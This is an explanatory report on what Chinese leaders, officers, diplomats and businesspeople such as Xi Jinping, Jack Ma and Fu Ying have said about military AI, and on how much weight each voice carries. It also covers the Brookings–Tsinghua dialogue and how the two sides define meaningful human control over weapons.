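# What Chinese leaders, officers and business figures say about military AI

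## Who speaks for China on military AI, and how much weight does each voice carry?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to steer drones and missiles, sift intelligence, advise commanders and, in some designs, choose targets. China and the United States are both developing it on a large scale. Since 2017, prominent Chinese figures have spoken publicly about it in very different tones. Jack Ma, a founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, warned that technology could cause a third world war. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has written about the dangers of AI in war and helped start talks with Americans on the subject. Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, has told the military to adopt AI.

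The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not from the government's ministries. Even the Ministry of National Defense deals mainly with foreign militaries and the press. A diplomat who promises restraint at the United Nations works for a ministry that has no command over the army. Foreign headlines tend to attribute all of these statements to "China", which misleads readers about how much authority each speaker has over the military.

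### From the Party leader to the private entrepreneur

*Peace Through Strength*, a War on the Rocks article on Chinese deterrence, points out that a statement's authority depends on the speaker and the organisation behind them. On military AI, the voices rank roughly as follows, from most to least binding.

| Speaker | What the words can commit China to |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, as Party leader and commander | The direction of Party, government and armed forces together |
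| Party documents and national plans | Goals that officials and officers must work towards |
| Ministries and diplomats | The state's official position, and treaty duties once China ratifies them |
| Serving officers | Little beyond their own command, unless they are relaying a decision from above |
| Executives of state arms firms | Their firm's products and contracts |
| Retired officials and scholars | Nothing, though some pass on official messages |
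| Private entrepreneurs | Their own company, at most |

Xi's words carry the most weight because senior officials study the general secretary's remarks on their own field and then write them into policy. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* gives an example from another technology. Xi spoke about blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies, in October 2019, and in June 2021 two government bodies cited the speech in their guidelines for the industry. His speeches set a direction, but the plans and budgets come later or stay secret. In 2017 Xi urged a Party congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", yet Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found that the Central Military Commission had still not published a formal strategy for this.

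Documents take longer to produce than speeches and state positions more firmly. The line in the 2017 congress report carries extra weight because the leadership settles the report's text in advance. That same year the State Council, China's cabinet, included AI for command decisions and defence equipment in its national AI plan.

The American research organisation RAND published a guide to judging Chinese military threats, *The Signal and the Noise* (2021), which is also useful for weighing statements from the ministries. The first of its six questions is whether the foreign or defence ministry, or anyone above them, has issued a warning. RAND wrote the questions for threats of force rather than remarks about technology, but ministry level seems a sensible threshold for both.

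RAND's test case was an English-language tweet from 2021 by Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, who wrote that Chinese missiles would probably hit Australian soil if Australian troops fought in the Taiwan Strait. Chinese-language state media did not widely repeat the threat, and the defence ministry's spokesperson criticised Australia without threatening it. RAND concluded that the tweet was very unlikely to be an authoritative signal, though what the Global Times prints still gives some idea of which opinions the authorities will tolerate.

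The weight of an officer's words depends on the officer's post, and posts have become insecure. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of two senior officers, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. On 28 August, CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported Zhang's removal. By late October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), the commission consisted of Xi and a single general, Zhang Shengmin. An old speech by a top commander may therefore come from someone the Party has since disgraced. Much of what lower-ranking officers publish on AI is part of a debate among themselves. *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) describes the PLA as debating a future form of war rather than following an agreed plan.

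Executives of state arms firms know the hardware, but they also sell it. Kania warned that nobody can tell from a weapon's appearance how much it does by itself and how much a remote operator does, so the executives' claims are hard to check.

Former officials cannot commit the country to anything, but RAND still asks whether Beijing has sent consistent messages through "trusted intermediaries, especially former officials". A remark by someone like Fu Ying carries more weight if a ministry is saying the same thing, and less if nobody else is. An entrepreneur such as Ma speaks only for himself, though his remarks are still evidence of what a rich and well-connected person believed, or at least thought it safe to say.

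### How a study session becomes a readout

Several of Xi's best-known remarks on technology come from study sessions of the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people at the top of the Party. *High Politics in China* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, explains that the Politburo discusses policy proposals and checks progress at its ordinary meetings, which are generally monthly. At a study session, an expert briefs the members on one subject so that the leadership can take in ideas and agree on a common position. This account suggests that remarks from study sessions are better evidence of the leadership's position than of its decisions.

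*The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020) says that Politburo members or central Party offices propose topics, the Party's Central Policy Research Office manages the content, and the general secretary presumably makes the final decision. *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕* (Tanaka, 2007), a Japanese summary of a Chinese magazine's report, says that preparation took about three months, drafting teams sometimes competed, and two Party offices had to approve the text. Qin Yaqing, a scholar who lectured in 2004, recalled four months of work and several mock seminars for a 45-minute talk.

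The session lasts around two hours, with some 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 of closing remarks by the general secretary. Scholars gave every lecture in the first term of Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. In his own first term, Xi invited 35 people who were not scholars, many of them officials. Gore thought in 2020 that the sessions were turning into "policy signalling or political charade". Scholars have still lectured since then, including a university professor at the session on AI in April 2025.

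Afterwards, the state news agency Xinhua publishes an official summary, known as a readout. It includes the topic, the lecturer and some of the general secretary's remarks, but omits the discussion. Gore calls these releases "sanitised". The Party sometimes publishes the full speech years later, as it did in August 2020 with Xi's November 2015 remarks on Marxist economics. Until then, quotations of Xi from a readout are limited to the remarks its editors selected.

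Much of a readout is also formula, so the sentences worth reading are the ones that change from one readout to the next. Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第十六次集体学习时强调* summarises a July 2024 session on border, coastal and air defence. Xi sends greetings to the troops before Army Day, an officer from the Central Military Commission gives a talk, the Politburo listens "attentively", and Xi delivers an "important speech". The July 2026 readout has the same steps in nearly the same words.

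### The session of 30 July 2026 in Chinese and English

That 2026 session dealt with modernising the armed forces, and Xinhua released at least three texts about it the next day. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), is time-stamped 12:04. The government's English website posted a short notice, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), at 12:40, and the website of the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, ran the same item at 13:08. The notice covers political guidance, innovation, the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027 and the holiday greetings, but does not mention AI, drones or combat.

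*Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), a report in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, quoted Xinhua on an "intelligent military system". The short notice does not contain that phrase, so someone who read only the notice might have suspected foreign reporters of making it up.

The phrase is genuine. In the full Chinese text, Xi wants the armed forces to make greater military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (无人智能技术), extend their information networks, and build an "intelligentized military system" (智能化军事体系) step by step. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), a longer English version published later, at 15:28, includes the sentence. The earlier notice was a shortened version, and nothing suggests that Xinhua was hiding the passage from foreigners.

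The longer English version departs from the Chinese in other ways. In Chinese, Xi turns first to political loyalty, with the demand that the gun always obey the Party, then to corruption, and only then to fighting power and the sentence on intelligent technology. The English editors moved fighting power ahead of loyalty and cut the closing passage on cooperation between military and civilian authorities. China Daily's *Xi* (2026) restored both the passage and the Chinese order of topics the following day. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption and the line about the gun. It also dated the session to Friday, the day of the release, although it took place on Thursday. Whether readers saw a speech mainly about technology or about obedience therefore depended on which report they read.

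Xi's sentence is about AI, although the Chinese readout never uses the ordinary word for it, 人工智能. The sentence includes "intelligentized", which the PLA uses to mean built on AI. Varma instead bases the headline claim that Xi wants more "use of AI" on the word "unmanned", explaining that "Unmanned technologies broadly mean AI tools". That definition is too broad, because a drone with a pilot on the ground is unmanned and may contain no AI.

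In *The Chinese PLA @ 99…*, Saxena (2026) also concludes from the session and the commentaries that followed it that slow "intelligentisation" is one of the PLA's main problems. The Chinese readout contains the word "gradually" (逐步) but no complaint about the pace. Saxena may well be right, but this judgment comes from an analyst, not from Xi.

### The vocabulary and its translators

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for a stage of war built on AI. It follows "informatized" warfare, which is built on information networks. Iida describes an expected change in command, in which officers and AI would make decisions together, each supplying what the other lacks.

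"Intelligentization" is awkward English because it follows the Chinese 智能化, whose ending 化 works like "-ize" and marks a process, so the term describes something that AI is transforming. Xinhua's "intelligent" reads better, but readers could take an "intelligent military system" to mean a well-designed one. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) keep "intelligentization" in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* and call it a top priority of Xi's. Kania noticed that PLA writers discuss "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). Their wording emphasizes how intelligent a weapon is, whereas arms control debates are usually about whether a human still controls it.

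Core technologies (核心技术) are the components an AI industry depends on. The readout of Xi's April 2025 session on AI gives high-end chips and basic software as examples. Xi wanted AI hardware and software to be 自主可控, "independent and controllable", meaning that no foreign supplier or government could cut them off or interfere with them. CSIS's bilingual *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* translates the phrase as "autonomous, controllable".

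That translation is defensible but can mislead. 自主 is also the word used in "autonomous weapon", but here it refers to the country's autonomy, not a machine's. 可控, "controllable", appears again later in the same readout, where Xi says AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, and there it means that people can keep the technology under control. Readers of Chinese statements therefore have to check whether "controllable" refers to supply chains or safety. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also translates 新型举国体制 as "new national system". "New whole-nation system" is clumsier, but it keeps the sense of 举国, "the entire country". In this system the state directs and pays, firms compete, and all of them work towards one technological goal.

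Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the policy of moving technology, people and contracts between civilian firms or universities and the armed forces. Official Chinese translations have tended to use "integration", while American officials prefer "fusion". Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) treats the policy as the working principle of China's military and arms industry. Kania cites, as one example, a Tianjin centre that partners with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and works on coordinating unmanned systems such as undersea drones.

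The July 2026 readout does not contain the term "military-civil fusion". Xi spoke instead of 一体化国家战略体系和能力, which China Daily translated as "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", and of closer work between the military and civilian authorities. It would be rash to infer from the change in wording that Beijing had given up the policy.

### A race that China warns of and takes part in

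In October 2019 Chinese diplomats told a United Nations meeting that the world needed a legally binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons, to prevent "automated killing by machines". Chinese arms makers were then developing missiles, drones and vessels with more autonomy, and Kania judged that China, like other major powers, did not seem eager to restrict itself. Both the warnings and the military development have continued. Chinese diplomats, former officials and businesspeople have warned of an AI arms race or of war, and in July 2026 the PLA's commander called for an intelligentized military system.

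Xi's instructions as commander carry more authority than a diplomat's statements because he can order the PLA to act. But a speaker's rank only shows how far a statement binds the country, not whether the speaker means it. Warnings about an arms race are hard to judge by China's actions, since a government that dreaded a race might still join it for fear of losing. A government that only wanted its rivals to slow down would also issue much the same warnings.

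## What did Jack Ma mean when he said technology could cause a third world war?

Ma was warning about unemployment and inequality. He thought new technology would put many people out of work while making others rich, and that countries which handled this badly might go to war. In the published accounts of these talks, he never mentions drones, missiles or any other military use of AI. A widely read American report nevertheless presented one of the talks as a warning about global competition over AI.

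### New York, Detroit, Wuzhen and Davos

Ma's talk of a third world war was hopeful at first. In June 2015, he told executives at the Economic Club of New York that "the third world war is going to happen", according to BuzzFeed News' *The 9 Most Interesting Things China's Richest Man Told* (2015). He said nations would fight it side by side against disease, poverty and climate change, using computers and data instead of guns.

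Jack Ma made the remark in June 2017, in an interview with the American business channel CNBC in Detroit. He was there for Alibaba's conference for American companies, which drew more than 3,000 business representatives, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Jack Ma in US, aims to attract more businesses* (2017). "The first technology revolution caused World War I," Ma said, and the second caused World War II. He added that the "third technology revolution may cause the Third World War."

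Bryan (2017), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning 'may cause the Third World War'*, linked Ma's warning to his expectation that the technology would displace workers and strain political systems, with some people winning heavily and others falling behind. Karinja (2017), in *In 30 years time people will only work 4 hour days*, also tied the warning to machines eliminating jobs. Both articles make the link in the reporter's words, not Ma's, but it fits his other remarks. He predicted a painful 30 years and a widening gap between rich and poor unless governments made "hard choices". He told state leaders to "move fast", because "you have to repair the roof while it is still functioning".

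Much of the interview was still cheerful. Ma thought people might one day work four hours a day, four days a week, and said that in the end "humans will win". Sabin (2017) pointed out that Ma's fear differed from Elon Musk's, which was that machines would turn on people.

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, in December 2017, Ma went back to the hopeful version. The translated speech in Pandaily's *Jack Ma* has the same sequence of revolutions and wars, but the third war is against disease, poverty and climate change. Ma asked the audience to believe in "young people rather than weapons".

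A month later, in January 2018, Ma spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos to members of two networks the Forum runs for younger people. This time he gave both versions. He said any third world war ought to be against disease, pollution and poverty, but "If we don't align together, human beings are going to fight each other", according to the World Economic Forum's *Jack Ma on the IQ of love* (2018). His reason was that every technological revolution leaves the world unbalanced.

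Some reports made Ma sound more pessimistic in that session than he was. The Forum's selection and The News Minute both quote him as calling AI and big data a threat to human beings. A much fuller transcript appears on an Indonesian-language blog, *Social Problem* (2023). It seems to come from automatic captions and garbles many words, but in this passage Ma apparently describes a debate about whether AI threatens people and says he dislikes that debate. In all three versions, he then says that AI should support human beings, which makes more sense as a reply to that debate.

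Ma returned to Davos in January 2019 and spoke to young entrepreneurs. Retail Gazette's *Alibaba's Jack Ma warns technology could lead to next world war* dates the talk to a Friday, but Business Standard's *No experts for tomorrow, they are only for yesterday* (2019) had already carried an agency report of it on Wednesday 23 January. He began by saying that technology was good for people and could create many jobs. He said that every new technology also causes worries, adding, "Worries, if you do not manage them well, create problems." Then he repeated the lines about the two world wars and said that the third revolution was on its way.

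### The argument and its missing step

Put together, the talks contain an argument with four steps:

1. A technological revolution destroys jobs and moves wealth from some people and places to others.
2. Governments fail to prepare. Schools go on teaching children to compete with machines, and small firms and poor countries stay shut out of world trade.
3. The people who lose out put political systems under strain.
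4. The strain ends in war, as Ma believed it had twice before.

Ma's argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. Unemployed workers might riot or vote out a government, but Ma did not explain why their country would then attack another one. His remarks on trade suggest a possible answer. When he opened Alibaba's Australian headquarters in February 2017, he said, "If trade stops, war starts." In January 2018, he warned against using trade as a weapon, in a line that Alibaba posted on Twitter and News Nation (2018) reprinted. He may have meant that angry voters would demand tariffs, which would turn countries against each other and lead to war. That would be a coherent view, but it has to be pieced together from separate remarks.

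The first step is also weak, because Ma kept changing his position on it, or at least his emphasis. In Detroit and at Davos in 2018, he said that machines would eliminate many jobs. In Wuzhen, he said that new technology does not make people lose their jobs. He gave the example of imperial officials who resisted railways because they feared porters would lose their work, though China now has more than two million railway workers. In September 2018, he told a conference in Tianjin that people should stop worrying about AI taking their jobs (China Daily, 2018). The most charitable interpretation is that he expected new jobs to appear eventually and was worried about the years in between.

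Ma's proposals also suggest that he had a social problem in mind. He asked governments to help workers into new jobs and to change what schools teach, with more room for independent thinking, teamwork, sport and art. He also wanted them to open trade to small businesses. At Davos in 2019 he promoted free-trade zones for small companies, and Alibaba had a scheme for tariff-free trade in transactions below $1 million. Alibaba makes its money by connecting small sellers with buyers, so freer trade for small businesses would also have benefited the company. This helps to explain why he raised trade so often, though it doesn't mean his worry about war was insincere.

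### Did Ma fear a contest over AI?

The American analyst Gregory Allen read the 2019 talk differently. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, he lists Ma among Chinese figures worried about an AI arms race and writes that Ma "said explicitly" at Davos that global competition over AI could lead to war.

The quotation in Allen's footnote does not support the word "explicitly". In it, Ma talks about the first two revolutions and the arrival of the third, but does not mention AI or competition. Retail Gazette and Choi, in *Technological revolution could plunge us into another world war*, reported the context of his remarks, which was about worries, social problems and sharing the benefits of globalisation.

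The 2018 session, which the report does not cite, supports Allen better. Explaining why an unbalanced world is dangerous, Ma said that "somebody used to be number one, suddenly began number two", while number three might move to the top. If "somebody" means a country, Ma was talking about rivalry between powers, and many listeners would have taken it that way because the American and Chinese economies were the two largest. But he could equally have meant companies or people, and he next talked about how to plan a career at 30, 40 and 50. Even if he meant countries, he was saying that technology upsets their ranking, not that they are racing to build AI.

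Ma's words therefore support the social reading. Rivalry between states is at most a minor theme, and he does not mention an arms race.

Ma came closest to taking a position on military AI as co-chair, with Melinda Gates, of a 20-person panel that, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*, advised the UN Secretary-General. In a 2019 recommendation, reproduced in Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the panel wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." The recommendation was a joint text and covered autonomous systems in general.

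### Did technology cause the two world wars?

Ma's dates do not fit his claim that each technological revolution caused a world war. In Wuzhen he said the steam engine appeared more than 200 years ago and electricity more than 100 years ago. By those dates, both revolutions were under way before 1914, and no new one began between the wars that could have caused the Second World War. Steam power also spread between 1815 and 1914, when Europe had political revolutions and several wars but no general war.

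Historians of the First World War's causes argue mainly about the role of governments. In 1961, the German historian Fritz Fischer blamed the ambitions of Germany's leaders, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread the responsibility across several governments. Some historians who built on Fischer's work come closer to Ma's view, arguing that the German elite risked war partly to hold off the socialist movement that industrial growth had produced. But in their account the danger came from the elite's fear, at a time when most German workers had jobs.

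The Second World War fits better, up to a point. German unemployment reached about six million in early 1932, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Without the Depression, Hitler would probably not have taken power. But most of that unemployment came from a financial collapse and a fall in demand, not from machines. Moreover, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues found in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008) that the unemployed turned more to the Communists, while the Nazis gained heavily among shopkeepers, small farmers and other self-employed people on low incomes. Britain and the United States also went through the Depression without starting a war.

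For the argument to hold today, AI would have to destroy jobs faster than people could find new ones, and governments would have to fail to compensate those who lost out. Public anger would then have to bring to power leaders who wanted war or stumbled into one, and the fear of nuclear retaliation would have to fail to stop them. Each of these could happen, but two world wars, chosen in hindsight, are poor evidence that they tend to happen together.

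History better supports Ma's remark about number one and number two, though he hardly developed the idea. Germany overtook Britain in steel production before 1914 and used its new wealth to build a fleet that alarmed the British. Many historians count that rivalry among the causes of the First World War. On this reading, technology would be dangerous because it shifts power between states, whether or not anyone loses a job.

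### How far did Ma speak for Beijing?

Ma was close to the state in some ways. The People's Daily identified him as a Party member in 2018, and the government named Alibaba one of its "AI Champions" that year. Some of his remarks also matched official policy. In April 2018, when Xi was saying much the same thing, Ma said that "the market for chips is controlled by Americans" and that any country needs core technologies in case the Americans stop selling, according to the CNAS report.

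Ma was more independent on other subjects. When world leaders at Davos called for regulation of technology in 2019, he argued against it (Zillman 2019, *At Davos, World Leaders Are Calling for Tech Regulation*). At a finance conference in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, he accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation. Ten days later the Shanghai stock exchange halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi personally made the decision. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ma, who had stepped down as Alibaba's chairman in 2019, was not seen in public for about three months and later spent long periods abroad.

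So Ma could say things in public that the leadership had not approved. The authorities did not punish him for talking about a world war, which suggests they found the remark harmless, but nothing indicates that they asked him to make it.

In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row when Xi met the heads of private companies in Beijing, and state television showed the two shaking hands. Six other entrepreneurs gave speeches at the meeting, but Ma did not. Investors took his presence as a sign that the campaign against him was over, but it did not make him a spokesman. When he addressed staff of Alibaba's cloud business that April, he returned to an old theme, that AI should understand and serve people rather than replace them.

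### The allegations against Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, the company passed on customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and its employees told the PLA about software flaws that the makers had not yet fixed. The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them false and questioned the motives of whoever leaked the memo. Later that month Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had told Congress that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that assist the Chinese military. Alibaba replied that it was not a military company and took no part in military-civil fusion.

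Allen wrote in 2019 that essentially all big Chinese technology firms cooperate with the armed forces and security services, and that the law requires them to. If that is right, some cooperation by Alibaba would be unsurprising, but this general claim is not evidence for the memo's specific allegations, and the intelligence behind them remained secret. The allegations also concern data and hacking rather than AI weapons. Ma had stepped down as chairman six years before the memo, so the allegations, even if all true, reveal little about what he believed when he spoke in Detroit.

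## What has Fu Ying argued about AI and war, and what came of the talks Fu helped to start?

Fu Ying argues that AI could bring China and the United States into a conflict that neither wants, and that the two countries have to work out limits together. In 2019 she called this a shared duty. By 2025 she was mainly blaming Washington for the lack of progress. The unofficial talks her research centre began with Americans in 2019 have produced glossaries and detailed proposals, but there is little public evidence that they have changed what either government does.

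Fu spent most of her career speaking for the Chinese state. She was ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, then vice foreign minister, and later chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. In November 2018 Tsinghua University in Beijing founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), with Fu as its first chair. The centre is close to the government, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that it takes research commissions from several ministries, including the foreign ministry.

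### Fu's argument from 2018 to 2026

On 15 July 2018 Fu gave a keynote speech at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua organises. According to CNAS, she said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the "threat of the new [AI] technology to mankind" and that countries should cooperate to prevent it. She added that China wanted a leading part in creating the norms. The quoted passages don't mention a particular weapon or give the United States a specific role. Fu also chaired panels on AI at the forum. In EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, the researcher Lora Saalman took the presence of people like Fu as a sign that the discussions were not purely academic.

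In November 2019, Fu sat on a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In her notes from the panel, published in Chinese the following April, Fu wrote that the first question was whether China and the United States would coordinate or confront each other. She argued that both had a greater duty than other countries to think ahead, because America led in innovation and China had done well in applying AI on a large scale. As a warning, she cited the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow went through many crises, some of which could have destroyed humanity, before they accepted any restraints. She asked whether the world needed an even bigger crisis this time. She also criticised Americans who wanted to decouple the two countries.

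In December 2020 the magazine Noema published "Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI", an article by Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Fu and Allen presented AI-enabled weapons as the danger and the United States as a partner in writing the rules for them. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu later described the rules that Chinese and American scholars had in mind, which would build the laws of war into AI weapons and forbid attacks with them on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams.

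Fu blamed the United States more when she spoke at events around the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. She said most people in China think of two kinds of risk, from using AI and from developing it. Fu (2025), in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*, added geopolitics as a third and accused the United States of "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" by trying to block China's technological progress. She wanted to combine the American lead in frontier AI with China's lead in applying it. She also recalled telling Kissinger and Schmidt that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand," a fear that extends beyond war between two states to the possibility that people might lose control to AI altogether.

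In Paris, Fu appeared on stage with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report. She defended open-source AI, saying that outsiders can find its faults quickly. Bengio thought bad actors could misuse it, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to spot. Open release also makes the technology available to any army that wants it, a problem Fu does not address in her published remarks.

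Fu's essay on major-power responsibility, which appeared after September 2025, contains her fullest account of how AI might endanger peace. Much of it retells, with approval, *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, so many of the warnings are theirs. Fu warns that AI systems can reach conclusions without showing their reasoning. If armed forces use such systems, each side will find it harder to guess what the other intends, and miscalculation becomes more likely. Fu also writes that AI can follow rules but cannot learn to reject war from having witnessed suffering. The proposed remedy, also from the book, is a strategic framework for military AI that is more sophisticated than the one for nuclear arms.

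Fu holds both countries responsible for the future in the essay, but the only policies she criticises are American. She complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" has shown little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. The essay's latest American example is from May 2023, so parts of the text seem to date from that year, and she may have meant Joe Biden's administration. If she did, the complaint was out of date when the essay appeared, because Biden's officials had held talks on AI with China in May 2024. Later in the essay, Fu lists talks with the United States among China's achievements.

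### How AI could start a war by mistake

Fu's speeches are vague about how a war would actually begin. Other Chinese officials and scholars have supplied most of the detail.

One of them, an unnamed official, told Gregory Allen of CNAS in 2018 that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may attack more readily. This is plausible, since the fear of losing soldiers is one of the main political restraints on using force. But a crisis can also be easier to calm when no soldiers are involved. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people over an unmanned aircraft would be disproportionate. Unmanned weapons might therefore lead to more small clashes but not more wars.

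Another worry is the speed of automated systems. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an example from cyber conflict given by Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has found out what happened. In a chapter of the Tsinghua report, Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, applies the same reasoning to conventional battle. Qi writes that by combining intelligence from many sources, AI lets commanders strike sooner, which leaves both sides less time to check. Commanders may also come to trust recommendations based on poor data or on material an enemy has faked.

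The most serious case Qi describes involves nuclear weapons. A country deters a nuclear attack by protecting enough of its weapons to be able to strike back. If AI helped the stronger side find those weapons, the weaker side might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would not prevent this, because it could happen without any machine malfunctioning or making a decision. Qi suggests a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which China has long advocated.

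Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is more concerned with faults, and warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent." In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a 2025 Brookings paper with replies from Chinese and American colleagues, Melanie Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases. Something starts it, perhaps a software error or an unauthorised order. A machine then acts, its action has an effect, and the harmed country responds. That country sees what the machine did but not why. Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, adds that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the target of an attack might not know which kind of force it was facing.

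A similar fault occurred in September 1983, though it did not lead to war. A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the computer's warning, and he doubted it. Sisson writes that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of a military crisis caused by AI, and Sun agrees that there is too little data on real failures.

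Xiao and Qi disagree about why neither side slows down. Xiao calls the competition a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself and so frightens the other. Qi thinks the problem is worse, because both countries also want AI to change the balance in their favour. If Qi is right, reassurance will not be enough, since a government that no longer felt threatened would still want the advantage.

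### The problem of inspection

At a private round table during the 2018 forum, a senior scholar from a PLA think tank told Gregory Allen that he supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. But he thought this would be unusually difficult because "AI is low-cost and can be disseminated easily and cannot be monitored easily."

Software is much harder for inspectors to find than missile silos. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson. The same software may be in both civilian and military networks, and outsiders can hardly tell which military platforms contain AI. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose secrets, so one or both governments might refuse them.

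Kahl and the Chinese participants mostly propose steps that would be useful without inspection, and none of them argues that inspection is possible. Kahl wants each country to announce exercises with drone swarms and to share its testing procedures, though not its code. He also wants both to promise that a person will authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. Sun suggests logging AI failures by type and agreeing on forbidden uses that would work like taboos. He also wants states to demonstrate that human control is real, because in many systems the operator's role is "reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight".

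Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. China would notice if the United States held a large drone exercise without announcing it, but neither country could see whether the other's operators had studied a target or simply clicked "approve". The objection therefore still holds for the promises that matter most in a war. The replies do show, however, that two governments could reduce accidents and misunderstandings without first solving the problem of inspection.

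### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

CISS and Brookings opened their talks in October 2019. The talks are a Track II dialogue, which means that experts and former officials take part and nothing they agree binds a government. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity set up by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, supports the talks. Forrest told a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that they started when he discussed the danger of an unrestrained arms race with "a very senior leader".

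Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team. Most are academics, including a specialist in military law and another in how people interact with computers. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the PLA's National Defense University. Fu's name is not on the list. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified," who could be serving officers or officials, though the document doesn't confirm this.

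The two teams had met nine times by February 2024 and 14 times by June 2026. Their talks continued through a change of president in Washington and a long gap in the official dialogue on AI. Besides comparing vocabulary, the teams agreed to work through imagined military uses of AI to find the risky moments and draft rules for them.

### What each side means by human control

The experts spent years working on a shared vocabulary. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and by February 2023 they had reached a joint interpretation of 25. The two sides still published separate glossaries in 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 more risk-related terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

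"Meaningful human control" is the term on which most proposals for limiting military AI depend. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), it has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful.
- The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, allow them to control it effectively.

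In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts say the phrase is "not an official military term". They take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, such as target verification, aiming and the moment before a strike, rather than relying entirely on sensors or software.

The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions because the Chinese one is stricter about when a person steps in, and the American one about how much that person knows. If an operator has two seconds to approve each target that a computer suggests, a person has confirmed every strike, as the Chinese wording requires, but the decision is hardly informed in the American sense. In another case, a trained crew might launch a well-tested missile that searches a known area for enemy radars and picks one itself. The American definition could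 allow this if the crew understood what the missile would do and knew that the attack was lawful. The Chinese wording seems to rule it out, because nobody confirms the particular radar before the missile hits it.

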